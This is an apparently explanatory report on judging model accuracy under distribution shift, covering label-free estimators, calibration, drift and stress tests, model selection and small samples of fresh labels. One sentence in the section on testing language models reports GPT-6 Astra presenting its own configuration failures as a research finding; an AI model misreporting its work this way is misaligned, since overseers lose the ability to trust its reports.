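|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 31% | 31% |
| Influenza among patients with a fever | 77% | 30% |
| Influenza among the others | 9% | 1% |
| Influenza among all patients | 30% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | 87% | 77% |

Under label shift, an outbreak has made influenza more common. Under covariate shift, something else, such as another infection, has made fever more common, and a feverish patient is as likely to have influenza as before. Both explanations fit the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data exactly.

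Any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 87% would be ten points too high under covariate shift, and an estimate of 82% would be about five points off in both cases. Collecting data from more unlabelled patients would only confirm that 31% have a fever.

The general proof by Garg and colleagues has the same structure. Suppose two different rules for how likely each label is, given the input, both fit the old labelled data and the new inputs. Consider a model that, wherever the rules differ, gives an answer that is more likely under rule A than under rule B. This model is more accurate under A than under B, but an estimator receives the same information in both cases, so it can't be right in both. If the assumptions leave only one possible rule, the accuracy of every model follows from that rule and the new inputs. Accuracy is therefore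 identifiable for all models exactly when the assumptions determine the new labelling rule.

They illustrate the result with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, and state that every classifier's error under covariate shift differs from its error under label shift. This is false for some classifiers, and one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. The general result still holds because it needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

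Estimates can still be useful despite this result. A developer who knows that the clinic is in the middle of an influenza outbreak has good reason to prefer the label-shift estimate. ATC and the agreement line rely on regularities that have held across many benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than knowing the cause of the shift, but it is still useful. The proof does mean that a method's record on one kind of shift can't guarantee its accuracy on another.

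### Population changes and data faults together

A company's data pipeline can create the same ambiguity. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. Users' recorded activity can fall because they listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database operation fails and fills in zeros for users who are as active as ever.

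Suppose 10% of users had zero recorded activity in the old data and 60% of them cancelled, compared with 5% of the rest. A model that predicts cancellation only for users with zero activity is right on 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95%, or 91.5%. In the new data, half the users have zero recorded activity. If these users really stopped listening, importance weighting correctly estimates the accuracy as 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95%, or 77.5%. If most of the zeros come from the fault, only 16% of the users with a recorded zero will cancel, and the true accuracy is 55.5%, but importance weighting still gives 77.5%.

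Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with a real model and simulated changes. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score. They used optimal transport to pair each new user with a similar old user and copy the old label, which assumes that the recorded features changed but the outcomes did not.

| Change in the new data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
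|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only on the change that fits its assumption. When both changes happened, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either method, probably because the two changes partly cancelled out.

Their solution uses information from outside the model's inputs. The pipeline can record whether each database operation succeeded, how old each stored value is and which software version produced it. The developer uses these records to reproduce the fault on the old labelled data, then weights the result by features that the fault didn't affect. When data were missing from the streaming service's records, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points if the developer assumed no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the combined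 method. The combined method was usually the best across their datasets, but assuming no change was slightly better for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data, with an error of 2.9 against 3.4.

These results come from faults that the researchers injected, and the main experiments assumed that the developer had identified each one correctly. The errors grew when some faults went unidentified. In a 12-week simulation, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without injected faults, so the method had no record that could have revealed its cause.

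### Evaluators trained on other models' results

Another approach is to learn the relation between shift and accuracy from already tested models. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, built MetaEvaluator, a small neural network that predicts another model's accuracy from three measures of how far the model's internal features on the new data are from those on its training data. They trained it on 30,000 shifted test sets of 10,000 items each, with the true accuracies of a pool of reference models. To evaluate a new model, they use labelled test sets from the same collection to adjust a short list of numbers that represents the model, then apply the network to the unlabelled data.

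For five image classifiers outside the reference pool, the average error was 3.8 points, compared with 17.5 for ATC and 9.7 for the best competing method. Results were similar for turning questions into database queries. For language models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, Pham and colleagues had only the text of the answers, so they calculated the three measures with a separate language model. The average error was 4.7 points.

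ATC's error of 17.5 points is far above the 1 to 5 points that Garg and colleagues measured on most of their shifts. In the new study, software creates the image shifts by editing the lighting, materials, camera position and background, often several at once, and the models also differ. These results suggest that a label-free method's error on one benchmark is a poor guide to its error on another.

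MetaEvaluator has an advantage on its own benchmark because it trained on shifts from the same collection. Its average error rose from 3.1 points to 7.5 when the reference pool contained fewer than a quarter of the model types under test, and to 6.8 when the collection covered at most a quarter of the range of shifts. So although MetaEvaluator needs no labels from the new setting, it needs a large labelled collection that resembles that setting.

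### How many labels from the new setting would do as well

If the developer picks items from the new setting at random and has them labelled, they can estimate accuracy without any assumption about the shift. With n labelled items and a true accuracy of a, the estimate has an average absolute error of about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a) / n). Setting this equal to a label-free method's average absolute error and solving for n gives the number of labels that would do equally well.

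If the true accuracy is 80%, MetaEvaluator's error of 3.8 points is about what one would expect from estimating accuracy with 70 labelled examples. ATC's error of 0.8 points on the natural ImageNet shifts corresponds to about 1,600 labels, but its error of 18.3 points on objects with new subtypes corresponds to no more than five. Label-free estimates can therefore save a lot of labelling on familiar kinds of shift but almost none on unfamiliar ones. A hospital that can label 100 slides, each from a different patient, would have an average error of about 3 points, whatever the shift.

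More detailed estimates need many more labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are needed for prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels for one item, meant to contain the right label at least, say, 90% of the time for each class separately. A model can always achieve this by listing every label, but such a list is useless. The paper proves that if the shift is unrestricted, no amount of unlabelled data can determine how short the lists can safely be.

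The number of labels needed per class from the new setting grows with (1/ε²) × log K, where ε is the acceptable error in each class's threshold and K is the number of classes. In one experiment on recognising 60 human actions, the method needed at least 74 labelled examples of each class, or 4,440 in all, before it could exclude any label with 95% confidence. At 149 per class, its lists were still 2.25 times as long as those from a standard method without that guarantee. If the developer labels items at random, collecting 74 examples of a class that makes up 0.5% of the new data takes about 14,800 labels on average.

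## Checks beyond the test score: loss curves, calibration, stress tests and fresh labels

Few developers judge a model by its test score alone. During training they watch the loss, and before release they check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy and try it on altered inputs. After release they compare what users send with the old data. Most of these checks are cheap because they need no labels from the new setting, but for the same reason they can miss a large fall in accuracy there.

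### Loss curves

After each epoch, training software usually records the average loss on the training set and on a validation set that the developer keeps out of training. A loss curve plots both averages against the number of epochs. The standard loss for classifiers is −ln p for each item, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. This is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%.

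If the training and validation losses both stay high, the model is underfitting, and a larger model or longer training may help. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or rises, the model is overfitting, learning details of the training items that don't carry over to other items from the same source. The gap at any one moment is less informative than the trend, because many training procedures distort the images or switch off parts of the network only during training, which can push the training loss above the validation loss.

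Validation loss and validation accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the validation items, giving the right answer a probability of 90% on those and 10% on the rest, for a loss of 0.33. A few epochs later it is right on 92%, with a probability of 99% on those and 0.1% on the rest, and its loss is 0.56. The later model makes fewer mistakes but is far too confident in them. A developer who needs only the answers should keep the later model, and one who needs usable probabilities should keep the earlier one or correct the later one's confidence.

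A validation set from the old distribution can't reveal a shift. In the shape and background example, the model that follows the background has a loss of 0.16 on both training and validation data, so the loss curves show no gap. On data where the background misleads, the model's loss is 2.05, compared with 0.69 for always giving both classes a probability of 50%.

Leakage also hides overfitting. If the training and validation sets contain scans of the same patients, memorising patients lowers both losses, so the validation set should be split by group or time in the same way as the test set. A developer with data from several hospitals can also plot the loss for one hospital left out of training. If that loss starts rising while the ordinary validation loss is still falling, further training is probably fitting patterns specific to the training hospitals.

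### Calibration

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the labelled items into bands by the model's confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of items:

ECE = Σ (items in band / all items) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|.

| Confidence band | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
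|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 96% | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 300 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Here ECE is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 3 points. The model is overconfident in every band, so its average confidence (86%) exceeds its accuracy (83%) by the same 3 points.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. At 5% prevalence, a program that calls everyone healthy with 95% confidence has an ECE of zero and finds no sick people. Small samples also inflate ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy, chance alone produces an average gap of about 7 points when 200 items are divided into ten bands of 20, compared with 1 point for 10,000 items. An ECE of 7 points on 200 items is therefore no evidence of a problem.

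A model that is calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data. The model that follows the background is perfectly calibrated in training. On new photographs its average confidence is still 87%, but it is right on only 10% of them, and its ECE is 77 points.

Real shifts are usually milder, but their effect on calibration is still large. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in ECE. Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from accuracy on the new data by 6 to 30 points, so ECE there was at least that large.

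If a model has only become overconfident, a few hundred labels from the new setting are enough to fit a correction with one or two parameters. That correction can't help if confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested for this in two language models that write programs and then judge whether each program is correct. They compared several signals of whether to trust the verdict, including the model's confidence and classifiers trained on its internal activations. They measured each signal by its AUC, which doesn't change when confidence is rescaled.

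No signal transferred reliably from one programming benchmark to another. When only the programming language changed, a classifier using the part of the activations that controls the verdict beat plain confidence by 0.09 for one model, Qwen3-Coder, but no method was clearly best for the other, gpt-oss. Predicting whether the program itself was correct transferred better. Campos and colleagues attribute this largely to the predictors recognising problems that the model tends to fail, which is of limited help in choosing among several programs for the same problem.

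### Tests for changed inputs

In a drift test, a developer compares unlabelled new inputs with old ones to see whether both could come from the same distribution. The simplest version compares one feature at a time, such as average brightness or the share of photographs taken at night. A more general version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in importance weighting, and checks whether it beats guessing on held-out inputs.

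A statistically significant shift in the data can accompany a trivial loss of accuracy. In the day and night example, the model is right on 96% of daytime photographs and 80% of night-time ones. If the share of night photographs rises from 30% to 32%, its accuracy falls only from 91.2% to 90.9%. But with 10,000 photographs from each period, a difference in share this large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the test detects a shift. With more photographs, even smaller changes become significant, whether or not they matter for accuracy.

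Missing a harmful shift is the more dangerous error. No test on inputs can detect a concept shift, and tests that check each feature separately can also miss a change in how features occur together. In the shape and background example, each cue points to each class half the time, both in training and elsewhere, so separate tests on shape and background find no drift. But the two cues agree on 77% of photographs in training and only 26% elsewhere, and the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 10%.

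In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared drift with performance using a framework called LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and sorted the English prompts by month, user group and place. The user groups were based on how early people had started using the service and how many prompts they sent a day. The sorting gave 192 pairs of an old setting and a new one.

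For each pair they fine-tuned two copies of the same small language model, one on prompts and answers from the old setting and one on the same amount of data from the new setting. Both copies then answered prompts from the new setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the old-setting copy lost. Most of the comparisons not counted in the last two columns below were ties.

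| What changed | Pairs | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Old-setting copy lost | Old-setting copy won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, from 0 to 1, and random splits of the same prompts scored 0.96. The user groups had the most similar prompts of the three rows, yet their loss rate was twice as high as for a change of month. Measured drift tracked the loss rate better in the time comparisons, where both grew with the number of months between training and use.

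Seegmiller and Preum describe the average loss rate of 73% as a performance drop, which readers could easily mistake for a fall in accuracy. A copy could lose 73% of its comparisons while giving acceptable answers to nearly every prompt, if the other copy's answers were usually slightly better. The natural reference point is the loss rate between two equally good copies, not zero. If they tied on 16% of prompts, each would lose 42%, so the 44% loss rate for time is a small disadvantage.

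The figures for user group and place are far from that reference point. Differences in the quality of the groups' training answers can't explain this, because every pair of groups appears in both directions, so better answers would help the old-setting copy half the time. Part of the new-setting copy's advantage may come from familiarity with particular users, much as a random split helps a model that recognises patients. Frequent users often reused templates, and this copy trained on prompts from the same group of people, though not on the evaluation prompts themselves. The three base models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a service that trains on prompts from all its users would not face such sharp boundaries.

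### Stress tests and contrast sets

A stress test deliberately changes the inputs and measures the result. It is most informative when it changes one property and leaves the rest alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the left-right markers between X-rays. Because each altered item is paired with its original, the test also needs fewer items than a comparison with a separate sample. Suppose a model is right on 450 of 500 photographs, and after a colour change it gets 40 of these wrong and 10 of the others right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, and the 95% interval for the drop is about 2.7 points either way. It would be about 4.2 points either way if the altered photographs were a separate sample of 500.

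Some edits to a test item should leave the answer unchanged, such as putting a new background behind the same bird, while others should change it. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced the term "contrast sets" for groups of test items that experts make by slightly editing an original, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer and the judge" implies that the doctor visited the lawyer, but not that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model that answers "follows" whenever all the words in the conclusion appear in the original sentence gets exactly one item right in every such pair.

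A word-matching model would score 50% on those pairs, the same as random guessing between two answers. The share of pairs with both answers right separates the two, since it is 25% for guessing and 0% for word matching. This measure is also demanding for a capable model. A model with 90% accuracy would get both answers right on 81% of pairs if its mistakes were independent, and on only 80% if no pair contained two mistakes.

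Stress tests often reveal weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary test scores. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested nine training methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They added wind noise to the audio or blurred the video, and in other tests removed one kind of input to simulate a failed sensor. Every method lost a lot of accuracy, and some methods that raised ordinary accuracy made the model worse at signalling its own mistakes.

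Stress tests cover only the properties that the testers thought to change. They also don't measure how often those changes occur in use, so forecasting overall accuracy from 60% accuracy on blurred video requires knowing what share of the video will be blurred. Success on artificial changes is also weak evidence of success on natural ones, as Taori and colleagues found for ImageNet models.

### Choosing a model without data from the new setting

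Developers must also decide which of many trained versions to keep, and the rule they use can matter as much as the training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until its inventors specify such a rule. They built DomainBed, software for comparing these methods on image datasets that each contain several domains, and included three rules:

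- **Training-domain validation.** The developer sets aside part of every training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** The developer chooses the settings with the best average on the held-out domains and retrains on all the training domains. This assumes that the training domains and the new one are draws from a common population of domains.
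- **Test-domain validation.** The developer chooses with labelled data from the new domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods, but they report it with a limit of 20 looks at the data per method.

Before DomainBed, many papers did not state their rule for choosing settings, so readers could not rule out that researchers had tuned a new method, but not the baseline, on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave nine methods the same networks, image augmentation and budget of 20 random settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in all. One method was plain training, which pools all the training domains and minimises the average loss. The other eight used techniques such as making the network's features look alike across domains or giving more weight to the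 worst domain.

Plain training achieved state-of-the-art results across the datasets and beat the best published averages on four of them, by between 0.8 and 2 points. The comparisons with older papers somewhat overstate its advantage, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a 50-layer network on two of the datasets where most earlier work had used an 18-layer one. The comparison of all nine methods on the same network doesn't have this problem.

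Later work has questioned the benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a developer gains by choosing settings on the test domain. The gain was 0.1 to 1.3 points, about the size of many published improvements. It shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to be used for three test domains.

They also found that a network's starting weights can matter more than the training method. DomainBed's networks for photographs are first trained on labelled ImageNet images. On a dataset of household and office objects, retraining only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network. On sketches, which look very different from ImageNet images, retraining the last layer gave 45.9% and training the whole network gave 77.1%. When the ImageNet training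 had used no labels, training the whole network was more accurate on the household objects too. Yu and colleagues therefore regard starting from labelled ImageNet training as a leak of information about photographic test domains, and their revised protocol changed the ranking of ten methods. A developer who will use a pretrained network anyway can legitimately benefit from this information, but should not credit the gain to the training method.

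Plain training may also have done well because many of these benchmarks leave shortcuts useful, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025.

Dong and colleagues repeated the DomainBed exercise in 2026 for models that take several kinds of input. They compared plain training with eight specialised methods, gave each the same search budget and chose every model by training-domain validation. The last column below shows results for a model trained on labelled data from the new domain.

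| Task on an unseen domain | Plain training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

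Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal and stress that no method wins everywhere. The method that did best on the kitchen videos came last on motor faults. Their tables also support a more favourable reading. Three of the eight specialised methods had a higher average than plain training in all ten comparisons with several training domains, and one of the three, MOOSA, led by 3.5 points on average. Eight of the ten comparisons reuse two datasets, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, but plain training no longer matches the best alternatives here. On three of the four tasks, though, training on data from the new domain beat the best specialised method by 9 to 22 points, a much larger gap.

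### Fresh labels from real use

A random sample of labelled cases from real use avoids the assumptions behind label-free estimates, and it can be fairly small. With 200 labelled cases and a measured accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 percentage points either way.

| Fresh labels | 95% interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| 200 | ± 5.5 points |
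| 400 | ± 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |

Suppose a model scored 92% on a large test set and its accuracy in use is 80%. A 95% confidence interval computed from 200 fresh labels will exclude 92% more than 99% of the time, but with 50 labels it will do so only 56% of the time. If accuracy has fallen by 5 points instead of 12, the drop will be detected only about half the time with 200 labels, and detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 350.

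Fresh labels often cost little compared with the mistakes they can prevent. If a specialist needs five minutes per item and costs $120 an hour, 200 labels take 17 hours and cost $2,000. A model that handles 50,000 cases a year at 80% accuracy instead of 92% makes 6,000 extra mistakes. Even if the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that accuracy has dropped this far, the labels prevent an average of 600 mistakes a year, provided that the developer acts on the result. The labels pay for themselves if avoiding a mistake is worth more than about $3.30.

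The interval holds only for independent, random draws. If the 200 items come from 20 patients and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.3, they give only as much information as about 54 independent items, and the interval is almost 11 points either way. Cases that users complain about, or that the model marks as uncertain, are useful for finding faults but make accuracy look too low. Some labels come without extra labeling work, but only for certain cases. A bank learns whether an approved borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. To measure accuracy on all applicants, it would have to approve a small random share of those the model rejects.

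An automatic grader can make estimates from a small set of human labels more precise. Suppose a grading program scores 5,000 cases and a person also labels 200 of them. The developer takes the program's average over the 5,000 and adds the average of the person's score minus the program's on the 200, which removes the program's bias. If the two disagree on 10% of items, equally often in each direction, the interval narrows from 5.5 points to about 4.5. If they disagree on 16% or more, the combination is no better than the 200 human labels alone.

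### Testing language models on an organisation's own work

Open-ended work may have no single right answer to use as a label, so people have to grade what the model produces. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements on average.

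Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. These close scores hid opposite strengths, since Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164 while GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics.

Their successors' scores diverged on Epoch AI's tasks. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models were roughly tied on the index, but that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the tasks' requirements, 17 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. The index alone would have given an organisation with similar work no reason to prefer either model.

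The 17-point figure is less certain than it looks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison on October's 11 tasks has a 95% interval of about 17 points either way. The tasks also come from a single employer, and Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. Removing tasks that models pass makes them more likely to fail all the rest. For Epoch AI's own purchasing decision, however, these tasks are better evidence than a general index because they are the work the model would do.

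Grading by hand also caught mistakes that automatic scoring could easily miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

A model can score 65% and complete far fewer than 65% of its tasks. Hong and colleagues count a task with a 65% score as failed, because staff would reject the work or send it back. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten on about 1% of tasks. At 82%, it would do so on about 14%. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, counts only complete successes. People compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the model's work is at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor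 Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best of three newer models, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out.

### Which check reveals which failure

Fresh labels reveal most kinds of failure, but only as a drop in accuracy, so a developer needs the other checks to find the cause. In the table, "old data" means data from the same source as the training set.

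| Check | Overfitting | Leakage | Changed inputs | A shortcut that stops working | Changed right answers | A weak small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between loss curves, old data | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Calibration error, old data | Partly, as overconfidence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Drift test on unlabelled inputs | No | No | Yes, but not the effect on accuracy | Only if the mix of cues changes visibly | No | No |
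| Stress tests and contrast sets | Rarely | Sometimes, if altered items expose memorised ones | Only the changes tested | Yes, if testers suspect the cue | No | Only if testers vary what defines the group |
| Accuracy on a held-out domain | Yes | Yes, if it comes from shared groups | If the new setting is similar | If the cue differs between domains | Rarely | No |
| Accuracy estimate without labels | No | No | Often, on familiar shifts | Sometimes | No | No |
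| 200 random fresh labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the drop is large | Yes, if the drop is large | Yes, if the drop is large | No, too few items |
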